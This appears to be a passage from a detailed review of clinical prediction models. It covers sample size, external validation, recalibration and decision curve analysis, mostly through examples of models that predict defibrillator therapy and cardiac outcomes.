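P is the number of parameters the model estimates for its candidate predictors. R² is the proportion of variation in outcomes that the developers expect the model to explain. S is the shrinkage factor, the calibration slope they expect in new patients from the same source. A target of 0.9 allows for modest overfitting.

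The formula reproduces the Berlin requirement with a target shrinkage factor of 0.9, a P of about 31 and an R² of about 0.15. With only 514 patients, it gives a shrinkage factor of about 0.74, so a predicted risk of 40% would correspond to a true risk of roughly 32%, and a predicted risk of 4% to roughly 6%. To meet the target with 514 patients, the team would have had to cut P to about nine.

The formula is meant for regression, and more flexible methods usually need more data. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which random forests, another method based on decision trees, needed over 20 times as many events per candidate predictor as regression did. They also cite a 2023 review in which 73% of logistic regression models had too few patients.

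The Berlin team left out older records because treatment for heart failure had changed. This is sensible if the model is meant for today's patients, but it leaves the sample too small for so many predictors. Recent data from more hospitals would help enlarge the sample without adding records of outdated treatment.

Ebrahim's simulations suggest that even a few thousand patients may not be enough to reliably produce a well-calibrated model. He called a model weakly calibrated if its average risk, calibration intercept and slope were all close to ideal. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10% or 30%, regression and the two better foundation models met this standard in 63% to 83% of samples. With an event rate of 3%, they met it in 35% to 50%. A developer has only one sample and cannot tell whether the model trained on it meets the standard.

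### How much one patient's prediction can vary

A sample can be large enough to estimate the average risk but far too small to estimate individual risks. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) simulated a population in which half the people have the event. They drew 1,000 samples of 100 people each and developed a model on each sample. The average predicted risk was between 42% and 58% for 95% of the models. But for one person with a true risk of about 50%, predictions ranged from 14% to 85%.

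In that example, estimating the average risk to within 5 percentage points takes 385 people. Individual predictions still varied widely at that size. Even with 5,000 people, predictions for someone with a true risk of 50% could be off by about 10 points. By the same formula, about 200 patients would have been enough to estimate the average risk in Berlin.

Developers with only one sample can use the bootstrap to see how unstable their predictions are. They rebuild the model in, for example, 1,000 bootstrap samples and apply every rebuilt model to each original patient. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* recommends plotting these predictions against the original model's prediction, with a range that contains 95% of them. The plot shows how much predictions depend on which patients happened to be in the sample. It does not show errors from a wrong label or time zero,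 because every bootstrap sample shares them.

A wide range matters when it includes the risk at which the decision would change. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* found that a child with a predicted risk of 20% had a range from 10% to 30%. The threshold for high risk was 8%, so that child would be in the high-risk group anywhere in the range. If the 69-year-old defibrillator patient's predicted risk of 4% had a range from 1% to 12%, and his cardiologist would replace the generator at any risk above 5%, the choice of training patients could change her recommendation.

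## Tests in other hospitals, countries and registries

External validation can show how a model performs on patients from hospitals and years outside its training data. In defibrillator recipients, models tested this way have predicted death moderately well and arrhythmias poorly, with one exception from Berlin.

### A later year, another place or another kind of care

A temporal test uses later patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. It can reveal the effects of new drugs or coding rules, but the records still come from much the same staff and equipment. A geographic test uses patients from other hospitals or countries. A test in another care setting might apply a model from a specialist centre to patients at a general hospital, who are usually less ill.

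Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, recommend stating whether a test checks reproducibility (performance in patients much like the original ones) or transportability (performance in patients who differ from them). One of their two worked examples is a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its developers used 2,188 patients from the western United States in the GUSTO-I trial, and the test used 38,642 other patients from the same trial. The AUROC was 0.81 and the O:E ratio was 1.01. All the patients had entered under the same trial rules, so these results are mainly evidence of reproducibility.

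The other model predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. It was developed on data from 1,546 patients in Rotterdam and tested on 686 patients in a German trial. In the test, the C-index was 0.67 and the ratio of observed to expected recurrences was 1.27, so about 27% more patients had a recurrence than the model predicted.

### Why performance changes

A model's AUROC can fall at a new hospital even if every risk it predicts there is correct. Suppose half the patients at one hospital have a 5% risk and half have a 25% risk. A model that predicts these risks correctly has an AUROC of 0.70. At a second hospital, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 20% risk. The event rate is still 15% and the predicted risks are still correct, but the AUROC is only 0.60 because the patients' risks are closer together, which makes the patients harder to rank.

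Differences in patient mix explain part of the drop in performance in many external tests. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The models' median C-index was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in external tests. Adjusting for patient mix raised the external figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from testing the models on more uniform groups of patients.

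Event rates also differ for reasons the predictors do not capture. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other hospitals. A model trained on patients from the cancer centres could overestimate risk at other hospitals unless its predictors accounted for the difference.

Differences in measurement can be harder to spot. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network trained to detect hip fractures on X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other personal characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched patients on the scanner used and the priority of the X-ray order. The network had apparently relied on signs of how the hospital handled each patient, and these may differ at another hospital.

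More accurate measurements at a new hospital can make a model's predictions worse. A model trained on rough estimates of ejection fraction learns to give them little weight. At a hospital that measures ejection fraction precisely, that weight is too small, and the predicted risks are too close to the average.

Changes in treatment can alter patients' outcomes and make a model's predictions less accurate. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers tested it on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while deaths had fallen to 2.8%, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) had dropped from 0.73 to 0.37. Surgeons were operating on patients with higher predicted risk, and care had improved. The C-index,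 which measures discrimination (how well a model ranks patients by risk), stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so anyone monitoring only discrimination would have missed that the model increasingly overestimated risk.

A new hospital may also define the predicted event differently. For example, a model trained to predict defibrillator therapies where devices treat slow tachycardias will predict too many therapies at a hospital whose devices only record these rhythms.

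### Twenty data sets, each left out in turn

Researchers with records from several places can use internal–external cross-validation. With three hospitals, for example, they train a model on two and test it on the third, repeating this until each hospital has been the test hospital once. Because the test hospital played no part in training, the model gains little from learning practices specific to one hospital. It could gain from them under a random split, which would put patients from every hospital in both the training and test groups.

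The method produces one result per hospital, which shows how much performance varies. Analysts can summarise the results with a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result from a new, similar hospital should fall 95% of the time. This differs from a confidence interval for the average, which can be narrow even when hospitals differ greatly. However, each round tests a slightly different model, and the final model, trained on all the hospitals, has not been tested on data from outside them.

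Peek and colleagues applied this method to their 20 data sets from Europe, the United States and Israel, which covered 140,204 patients. They built separate models for three groups. For people with a defibrillator, they predicted appropriate therapy within 36 months, and for the others, they predicted sudden death or cardiac arrest.

| Group | Patients | Events | C-index of ejection fraction alone (95% prediction interval) |
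|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator, ejection fraction 35% or less | 7,543 | 1,326 | 0.50 (0.49 to 0.51) |
| No defibrillator, 35% or less | 25,058 | 1,193 | 0.53 (0.51 to 0.54) |
| No defibrillator, above 35% | 107,603 | 1,567 | 0.56 (0.37 to 0.74) |

The team then added information on medical history, blood tests, drugs, electrocardiograms and ultrasound scans. They tried a flexible regression model and a random forest, both treating death from other causes as a competing risk. In all three groups, both models had an average C-index very close to 0.5, with wide prediction intervals. Results were moderately good in some data sets of patients with an ejection fraction above 35%, but not in others.

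The ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) averaged close to 1 but varied widely between data sets, so the models predicted too many events in some and too few in others.

In a smaller analysis of 2,076 patients, the team tested whether adding magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of scar tissue in the heart improved the predictions. For defibrillator recipients, the C-index rose from 0.51 to 0.53. For patients with weak hearts and no device, it rose from 0.40 to 0.54, but the model without MRI had ranked most pairs in the wrong order, and adding MRI made it barely better than chance. For patients with an ejection fraction above 35%, the O:E ratio was about 0.37 with or without the scan, so the models predicted nearly three times as many events as occurred.

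Peek and colleagues conclude that neither ejection fraction nor the other predictors could identify patients with weak hearts who could safely go without a defibrillator, or patients with stronger hearts who needed one. They don't claim that ejection fraction is useless across its whole range. Two of the groups contained only patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less, and a predictor cannot separate people well when their values are similar.

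The models may also have done badly partly because the data sets differed. Some recorded both pacing and shocks, others only shocks, and definitions of sudden death varied. When a data set lacked a predictor entirely, the team estimated its values from patterns in the others. The C-index of 0.5 shows that a model built from such registries would probably fail at another hospital, but arrhythmias may still be predictable, because these inconsistencies would make a real relationship harder to learn.

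The team used only ordinary, short electrocardiogram recordings and did not consider genetic markers or tests in which doctors try to trigger an arrhythmia. Most of the data also predate newer heart failure drugs. Later research has explored some of these gaps. Chiba and colleagues cite a model using cardiac MRI with an AUROC of about 0.89 internally and 0.81 in an external group. This is more encouraging than the pooled MRI result, but the pooled study used seven data sets, so it could show whether performance varied between them.

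### Three other defibrillator models

For *Development and external validation of prediction models to predict implantable cardioverter-defibrillator efficacy* (2021), Verstraelen, van Barreveld and colleagues avoided many of the problems of pooling old records by recruiting patients specifically to build prediction models. The patients were Dutch, were about to receive a first defibrillator and had never had a dangerous arrhythmia. The model in *Optimizing patient selection for primary prevention implantable cardioverterdefibrillator implantation* (Kolk, Ruiperez-Campillo and colleagues, 2023) combines clinical facts with the raw electrocardiogram to predict non-arrhythmic death, defined as death without earlier appropriate therapy. A Chinese model in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Long-Term Mortality in Patients with Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues,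 2026) predicts death from any cause.

| Model | Outcome | Internal C-index or AUROC | External | Patients in external test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Appropriate shock | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1,450 |
| Dutch | Death from any cause | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1,450 |
| Kolk and colleagues | Non-arrhythmic death within three years | 0.90 | 0.79 | 460 |
| Chinese | Death from any cause | 0.71 | 0.70 | 114 |

The Dutch shock model performed almost as well in the new patients as in the original ones, but its performance was weak to begin with. Stable performance shows only that a model is not badly overfitted. The team collected the data for this purpose, so the model's C-index of 0.60 suggests that inconsistent records explain only part of the pooled study's poor result. Verstraelen and colleagues found no large group for whom a defibrillator offered too little benefit, though they describe some situations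 in which doctors might postpone implantation.

Deaths were much easier to predict than shocks in the same patients. The predictors the team selected for death included age, blood sodium and a blood marker of heart strain, which reflect how ill someone is overall. Whether a patient receives a shock also depends on a sudden electrical event and on how a doctor programmed the device.

Kolk and colleagues trained their model on 550 patients at one hospital and tested it at another. Performance fell from 0.90 to 0.79, but part of the fall may be chance because the internal estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.00. The external interval, 0.75 to 0.84, is narrower and gives a better idea of what another hospital could expect.

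The Chinese test provides weak evidence despite its C-index of 0.70, because the fourth hospital supplied only 114 patients, of whom 18 died. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.82. At five years, the calibration slope was 2.26, meaning the predicted risks were much too close together, but only 26 patients were still under observation by then. The Brier score was lower at the fourth hospital than in the internal test (0.13 against 0.17), but this is not evidence of better predictions, because a smaller share of patients died there.

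The fourth hospital's creatinine data may also contain an error. Creatinine is a waste product that doctors use to judge kidney function, and its median level there was 30 micromoles per litre, compared with 87 at the other hospitals. A value of 30 is unusually low for adults, and these patients were older than the rest. Their levels of urea, another waste product that the kidneys clear, were not lower. A mistake in units or data entry therefore seems more likely than unusually good kidney function.

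The team's data preparation would have partly hidden such an error. They standardised each measurement separately at the fourth hospital, subtracting that group's own average and dividing by its own spread. A patient with average creatinine for that hospital would get a value of zero, whether the average was 30 or 87. The test should have used the training hospitals' figures, because a doctor using the model for one patient has no group to average over and must use them too.

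### The third Berlin site

Chiba and colleagues tested their model on 220 patients at a third hospital site, without retraining or recalibrating it. Of these patients, 51 (23%) had appropriate therapy. The AUROC was 0.815 (95% confidence interval 0.739 to 0.884), about the same as in development. At the 16% threshold the team had fixed beforehand, sensitivity was 78% and specificity was 74%.

This result does not necessarily conflict with the pooled study's, because the two studies, which shared two cardiologists (Gerhard Hindricks and Nikolaos Dagres), used different information to predict risk. Peek and colleagues used information available at the start of follow-up, while the Berlin model also used later information, above all NSVT (short runs of ventricular tachycardia). The Berlin model's development AUROC of 0.68, with predictors limited to the first 90 days, is a fairer comparison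 with the pooled result.

The Dutch study supports this explanation. Its shock model also included NSVT, but only episodes known before implantation, and its C-index was just 0.60. NSVT appears to predict therapy much better when doctors can keep looking for it after implantation, or when the timing of the data gives the model an advantage.

An external test cannot distinguish between those two possibilities if it uses the same timing as the original study. The team collected data at the third site by the same rules, so any advantage those rules gave the model in development would also appear in the test.

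The patients also differed. The pooled study covered patients with coronary disease and excluded those who had received a device after surviving a dangerous arrhythmia. About 40% of the Berlin development group had received one for that reason, and the share was higher at the third site. NSVT was also more common there, which may have made patients easier to rank. Among the third site's patients with coronary disease, the AUROC was 0.77, but the interval was wide (0.61 to 0.91).

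The result is therefore good evidence that the model works at another site in the same healthcare system, with data collected in the same way, but it doesn't show that a doctor could have identified high-risk patients before implantation.

### PRAISE, a score for heart attack patients

Fabrizio D'Ascenzo and colleagues developed PRAISE to predict death, another heart attack and major bleeding in the year after an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related emergency). According to the review *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular pharmacotherapy*, they trained it on 19,826 patients and tested it on 3,444 others from a trial and several registries.

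The original paper, *Machine learning-based prediction of adverse events following an acute coronary syndrome (PRAISE)* (2021), reports that the AUROC rose in the external test, from 0.74 to 0.81 for another heart attack and from 0.70 to 0.86 for major bleeding. Moving a model to a new hospital does not improve the model itself, so the new patients were probably easier to rank, or their records separated bleeding from non-bleeding patients more clearly.

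A later test in an independent group was far less favourable.

| Outcome within a year | AUROC in the developers' external test | C-index in the later test | O:E ratio in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Another heart attack | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Major bleeding | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.11 |

PRAISE still ranked patients by risk of death reasonably well, but it predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred and about nine times as many major bleeds. The size of the bleeding error may partly reflect differences in how the two groups' doctors defined or recorded bleeding.

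The score's accuracy varied with treatment in GLOBAL LEADERS, a trial of two anti-clotting treatment plans. The score's predictions matched the observed rates well among patients given standard treatment, but overestimated death and bleeding among those given the experimental plan. A model cannot account for a treatment that was not in its training data, so its accuracy can differ even between patients in the same trial.

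### How many patients an external test needs

A small external test can miss serious calibration errors. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, give the usual formula for the uncertainty of the O:E ratio on the log scale. It leads to a simple rule for a 95% confidence interval, which runs from the estimate divided by F to the estimate multiplied by F:

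F = exp(1.96 × √[(1 − event rate) ÷ number of events])

At the third Berlin site, the event rate was 51 ÷ 220, or 0.232. The square root is therefore √(0.768 ÷ 51), or 0.123, and F is 1.27. If the estimated O:E ratio were 1, the true ratio could plausibly be between 0.79 and 1.27.

| External test | Patients | Events | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUSTO-I, death within 30 days | 38,642 | 2,716 | 1.04 |
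| Dutch, appropriate shock | 1,450 | 105 | 1.20 |
| Berlin, appropriate therapy | 220 | 51 | 1.27 |
| China, death | 114 | 18 | 1.53 |

These figures ignore patients whose follow-up ended early, so the true uncertainty in the Dutch and Chinese tests is somewhat greater. The precision of the O:E ratio depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients. The Dutch test had more than six times as many patients as the Berlin one but only about twice as many events, so its ratio is slightly more precise.

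A test with Berlin's event rate would need about 295 events and 1,270 patients to get an interval about 0.2 wide, from roughly 0.9 to 1.1. That sample size is only for checking the average prediction. A precise calibration curve requires more patients, particularly at high or low risks that few patients have.

Readers can also use the formula to check published results. For the GUSTO-I example, Riley and colleagues report an O:E ratio of 1.01 with an interval from 1.01 to 1.02, but with 2,716 deaths the interval should run from about 0.97 to 1.05. Their interval for the calibration intercept includes zero, which is consistent with the wider interval.

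Sadatsafavi and colleagues also estimate how much of the uncertainty in a test result comes from the chance selection of training patients. In their case study, it accounted for 12% of the total uncertainty in the Brier score but 78% in the calibration slope. A hospital that wants to know how one fixed model performs can use the ordinary interval. The 78% share suggests that researchers planning further work would learn more by enlarging the training data than by testing more patients.

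### Recalibration

If a model ranks patients well but gets the risks wrong, a hospital can often adjust its predictions without rebuilding it. The usual method works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the predicted risk:

new log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

The analyst estimates the intercept a and the slope b from local patients whose outcomes are known. If a is 0 and b is 1, the predicted risks don't change. Sometimes the analyst keeps b at 1 and estimates only a, which raises or lowers all the predicted risks. If a is 0.4, for example, a predicted risk of 4% becomes 6% and one of 40% becomes 50%.

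Changing b corrects predictions that are too extreme or too close together. If a is −0.6 and b is 0.72, a predicted risk of 4% becomes 5% and one of 40% becomes 29%. For models that predict when an event will happen, analysts similarly adjust the baseline risk over time.

The examples from Riley and colleagues need different corrections. The breast cancer model had an O:E ratio of 1.27 but a slope of 1.10, so its main fault was underestimating risk on average. The heart attack model had an O:E ratio of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72, because it overestimated risks above about 20%. Its predictions were good below 15%, the range in which doctors would most likely be choosing between treatments. Applying one slope to everyone could improve the high predictions but make the low ones worse. Riley and colleagues point out that a model with this kind of fault may still be useful without correction.

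Recalibration with a positive b does not change the C-index. It might correct the PRAISE score's predictions of death, but it could not fix the models in the pooled study. A hospital needs enough events to estimate a and b. With only 18 deaths, as in the Chinese test, the correction could easily add more error than it removes. After recalibrating, the hospital should check the model on patients whose data it did not use to estimate a and b.

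### Why no model is validated once and for all

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurement procedures differ between hospitals and change over time. A successful external test shows only that the model worked for the patients, places and years tested.

Researchers tested a model that predicted deaths from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, and its performance varied widely. The average O:E ratio was 0.65, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model could expect anything from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice as many. The interval for the C-index was also wide, from 0.63 to 0.87.

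They also criticise common rules for declaring success, including one that accepts a model if the confidence interval from the new test includes the original C-index. This rule is easier to pass in a small study, because fewer patients give a wider interval. The Chinese model passes because its interval of 0.58 to 0.82 includes the original 0.71, but in most tests of that size, a model whose true C-index had fallen to 0.60 would pass too.

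Van Calster and colleagues argue that confidence in a model should grow with the number and variety of its tests, rather than switch from "unvalidated" to "validated" after one. Although no amount of testing can cover the future, they accept that good results that differ little across dozens of varied hospitals would be important and reassuring. They also question journals that require an external test in every paper introducing a model, because developers may look for a single favourable data set and report only that.

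One recommended approach is to develop models on data from many places, measure how much performance varies between those places, and test a model locally before using it. Hospitals should then keep checking and updating the model. Heart attack registries are now large enough for the first two steps. For example, *Extension of the GRACE score* (2025) used data on 609,063 patients from ten countries to study models that predict death after the less severe of the two main types of heart attack and related emergencies.

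Local testing is harder for defibrillators. If 12% of recipients have appropriate therapy within five years, an O:E interval about 0.2 wide requires roughly 2,800 patients. A hospital that implants 150 devices a year would need almost 19 years to treat that many and another five to follow the last of them, by which time the model and the devices would be out of date.

A smaller local test can still rule out large errors. With 300 patients and 36 events, F is 1.36, which is small enough to detect an O:E ratio of 0.43, like that of PRAISE for deaths, but not one of 0.85. Hospitals that program their devices similarly could pool their results to detect smaller errors, provided they also report each hospital's result.

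### How often researchers test published models

Most published models are never tested externally. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 109 papers published between 1995 and 2020 that introduced regression models, and searched for later work that cited them. Only 18 papers (17%) had a model that was later tested externally. Counting tests in the original papers raises the total to 25 (23%). They found a published study of a model's effect on care for only one of the 109 papers.

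Models whose developers had published a usable version, such as a full formula or a scoring chart, were about four times as likely to get an external test at any given time, though the estimate is imprecise (interval 1.6 to 11.2). Other researchers need a usable version to test a model. For example, Riley and colleagues note that if a paper on a time-to-event model leaves out the baseline survival probability, nobody else can calculate a patient's risk from it. Larger development samples did not noticeably increase the chance of an external test.

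Some newer kinds of model may be tested even less thoroughly. In *Machine learning-based multimodal prognostic models integrating pathology images and high-throughput omic data*, Jennings, Broad and colleagues (2025) reviewed 48 studies that predicted cancer survival from microscope images and molecular data. All 48 used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and few tested their models on any other data. Only four assessed calibration.

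Doctors have used some of these models despite the lack of testing. Arshi and colleagues surveyed the developers and got replies about 34 of the 109 papers. For 17 of these, the developers reported that doctors had used the model in patient care, at a median of five sites. Developers whose models were in use may have been more likely to reply, so the true share is probably below half. But even if doctors had used none of the other models, the 17 would make up about one in six of the whole sample. Of the 17 models in use, 13 had no later published external test, and none had a published study of whether using it helped anyone.

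## Decision analysis: when a risk estimate improves a decision

Decision analysis estimates whether doctors would do more good than harm by acting on a model's predictions. It weighs the events the model correctly predicts against the unnecessary treatment its predictions would lead to. It uses the same records as external tests, which measure only how well the model predicts events in new patients.

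### Setting the threshold

Suppose a cardiologist must decide whether to act on a predicted risk, p. If the patient is going to have the event, acting does some good, B, compared with doing nothing. If not, acting does some harm, H. Acting is better on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The decision threshold, t, is the risk at which the two are equal:

t ÷ (1 − t) = H ÷ B

At a threshold of 10%, H ÷ B is 1 ÷ 9. A doctor who chooses this threshold considers missing an event nine times as bad as acting needlessly, and accepts up to nine false positives for each true positive. Van Calster and colleagues describe 10% as a commonly recommended threshold for using ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chooses 5% accepts up to 19 needless operations per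 cancer, while one who chooses 40% accepts up to three for every two cancers.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. Among 100 people with a 10% risk of heart attack, the drug would prevent one heart attack and cause one side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

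Many studies choose a threshold without considering harms. The Berlin defibrillator team chose the threshold that maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. In the Berlin development group, 15% of patients had appropriate therapy, so a point of sensitivity represented 0.15 patients per 100 and a point of specificity represented 0.85. The index therefore gave one missed event the same weight as about six needless actions (0.85 ÷ 0.15). A threshold of 15% implies the same ratio, and the team's threshold was 16%.

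The Youden index always favours a threshold near the event rate, whatever the doctor plans to do. In two of the Berlin team's other analyses, it gave thresholds of 12.5% and 19%, which imply accepting seven and about four needless actions per event, although a missed arrhythmia was equally serious in both. Chiba and colleagues agree that the threshold should depend on the intended action.

### Net benefit in the Berlin patients

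Net benefit puts true and false positives on one scale. For n patients, of whom TP are true positives and FP are false positives:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to identifying, among every 100 patients, seven who will have the event, with no false positives.

At the third Berlin site, 51 of 220 patients had appropriate therapy. The published sensitivity and specificity imply the counts below.

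| Threshold | Strategy | True positives | False positives | Missed events | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Follow the model | 40 | 44 | 11 | 0.144 |
| 16% | Act on everyone | 51 | 169 | 0 | 0.085 |
| 50% | Follow the model | 10 | 5 | 41 | 0.023 |
| 50% | Act on everyone | 51 | 169 | 0 | −0.536 |

At 16%, the model's net benefit is 40/220 − (44/220) × (0.16/0.84), or 0.182 − 0.038 = 0.144. Acting on nobody always has a net benefit of zero. The model's advantage over acting on everyone is 0.058, equivalent to about six extra true positives per 100 patients. Dividing this advantage by 0.16/0.84 converts it to about 31 fewer needless actions per 100 patients, with no extra missed events. Because there are so few events, a rough 95% confidence interval for the advantage runs from 0.02 to 0.09.

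A model can have a positive net benefit and still miss most of the patients who need help. At a threshold of 50%, the model misses 41 of the 51 patients who needed therapy, yet its net benefit is above zero. A doctor who uses that threshold considers a needless action as bad as a missed event, so she would prefer finding ten patients with five false alarms to finding none.

A decision curve plots net benefit at every threshold doctors might reasonably use. The line for acting on everyone starts at the event rate when the threshold is zero, and falls to zero when the threshold equals the event rate. A model is worth considering where its curve is above both that line and zero. Chiba and colleagues describe the gain on their curve as modest and dependent on the threshold.

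The curve should also include the simplest alternative to the model, which here is to flag every patient with NSVT, the model's main predictor. In the Berlin development group, the model flagged about 56 of the 77 patients who had therapy and 87 of those who did not, for a net benefit of 0.077 at the 16% threshold. Flagging everyone with NSVT would have identified 58 of the 77 and wrongly flagged 74 others, for a net benefit of 0.085, so the model's other predictors added no net benefit at this threshold.

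A model with a high AUROC may also add little net benefit. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.815 for the Berlin model, but at its 10% threshold its net benefit was 0.443, against 0.428 for giving every woman advanced surgery. That is a gain of only 1.4 true positives per 100 women. The gain was small because almost half the women had cancer, so a surgeon willing to operate at a 10% risk would have done almost as well by operating on all of them.

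Vickers and colleagues argue that any gain is worth having in theory, even one that isn't statistically significant, because someone who must choose now should take the option with the better expected result. But gathering a model's inputs can itself be a burden. To account for this, they suggest asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 50, she should subtract 1/50, or 0.02, from the model's net benefit. That would remove about a third of the Berlin model's advantage over acting on everyone. The deduction should be small for a model that uses routine records and larger for one that requires an extra heart scan.

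### The same model where events are rarer

Suppose another hospital uses the Berlin model on 1,000 patients, of whom 5% will need therapy, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model flags 39 of the 50 who need therapy and 247 of the 950 who don't. The positive predictive value falls from 48% to 14%.

The event rate among flagged patients is below the 16% threshold, so the average flagged patient is not at high enough risk to justify acting. The net benefit is −0.008, so the hospital would do better to act on nobody than to follow the model. This can only happen if the model is miscalibrated for the patients it flags, because patients with correctly predicted risks of 16% or more would have the event at least 16% of the time. Recalibration would lower the predictions, so the model would flag fewer patients.

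Miscalibration also makes it hard to choose between models by discrimination alone. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, cites a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one with the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor cannot tell from those facts which model would lead to better biopsy decisions, but a decision curve accounts for both discrimination and calibration.

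### Closer follow-up or no defibrillator

The Berlin team intended its model to guide follow-up after implantation, not to decide who gets a defibrillator. A flagged patient might have an extra clinic visit or a medication review. The 44 patients flagged needlessly would lose little, and the 11 missed patients would still have a defibrillator to treat their arrhythmias.

If a hospital used the same flag to decide who should have a defibrillator, those 11 patients, 8% of the 136 unflagged, would go without one. A doctor who would implant a device at any risk above 5% should therefore want one for the unflagged group as well. At her threshold, the net benefit is 0.171 for following the 16% flag and 0.191 for giving everyone a device. Using the published cut-off would therefore be equivalent to treating two fewer arrhythmias per 100 patients.

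A lower cut-off would not make the model suitable for this decision. Follow-up in the development group averaged just over a year, but a generator lasts five to seven years, so the risk over the life of the device is probably higher than the model's estimate. The model also relies on runs of tachycardia that defibrillators recorded after implantation, and a patient without a device has no such recordings.

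Chiba and colleagues also warn against using the model's device-setting predictors to guide treatment, because a new setting can change how often the device delivers therapy but leave the patient's risk of arrhythmia unchanged.

### High risk and high benefit

The benefit of a treatment is the difference between a patient's risk without it and with it. Doctors often offer treatment to the patients at highest risk on the assumption that they will gain the most, which is not always true. Someone with a 30% risk of dying gains little from a defibrillator if the likely cause is cancer or a heart too weak to pump.

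The MADIT-ICD benefit score predicts how much a patient will benefit from a defibrillator by combining a score for fast ventricular arrhythmias with a score for death without an earlier arrhythmia. Researchers developed it on about 4,500 people from the MADIT defibrillator trials, according to the review *Prophylactic ICD Survival Benefit Prediction*. In the group with the highest predicted benefit, 20% had an arrhythmia and 7% died without having had one. In the group with the lowest, 11% had an arrhythmia and 12% died without having had one.

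The Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2024 Guideline Focused Update on Management of Cardiac Arrhythmias* advises doctors to consider both the risk of dangerous arrhythmias and the risk of non-arrhythmic death before implanting a preventive defibrillator. It cites a study of 475 patients with devices that coordinate the two ventricles. In the highest-benefit group, 14.4% had dangerous arrhythmias and 3.3% died, compared with 1.8% and 19.4% in the lowest-benefit group. The guideline labels these deaths arrhythmic, but this is evidently an error for non-arrhythmic, since the lowest-benefit group had far more deaths than dangerous arrhythmias.

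Patients with the same risk of a shock from an implanted defibrillator can have very different chances of living long enough to benefit from the device, and a model that predicts only shocks can miss this difference. In a German registry analysed in *The role of comorbidities on periprocedural complications and outcomes*, about 13% of recipients had a shock within a year, whether they had few other illnesses or many. But 72% of the patients with the most other illnesses had a high risk score for non-arrhythmic death, compared with 37% of those with the fewest.

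The MADIT score does not measure benefit directly, because it compares two risks among people who had defibrillators. It cannot show how many people in the lowest-benefit group would have died without one. The device may have saved some of their lives, since 11% of them had a fast ventricular arrhythmia.

### How past treatment hides risk

A low predicted risk may mean that a patient is safe without treatment, or that similar patients did well because they were treated. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated such patients intensively. A doctor who sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk would have denied them that treatment.

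QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to offer cholesterol-lowering statins, has a similar weakness. Its developers did not account for statins that patients started during follow-up, so some of its risk estimates may be low partly because patients took these drugs.

Adding treatment as a predictor does not solve the problem. PREDICT, a New Zealand model, estimates that a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs has a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the entry to "no drugs" lowers the estimate to 11%, but stopping the drugs would not protect her. The estimate falls because doctors prescribe the drugs mainly to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises risk and is not among the model's predictors.

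Training only on untreated people would give her about the same 11%, because those people were healthier to begin with. Training only on treated people has the opposite fault. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs or heart. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide who should start it.

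Treatment decisions can also make the outcome unknowable. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 people in hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or the patient had died of another complication, so nobody could know whether they would have recovered consciousness with continued treatment. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery.

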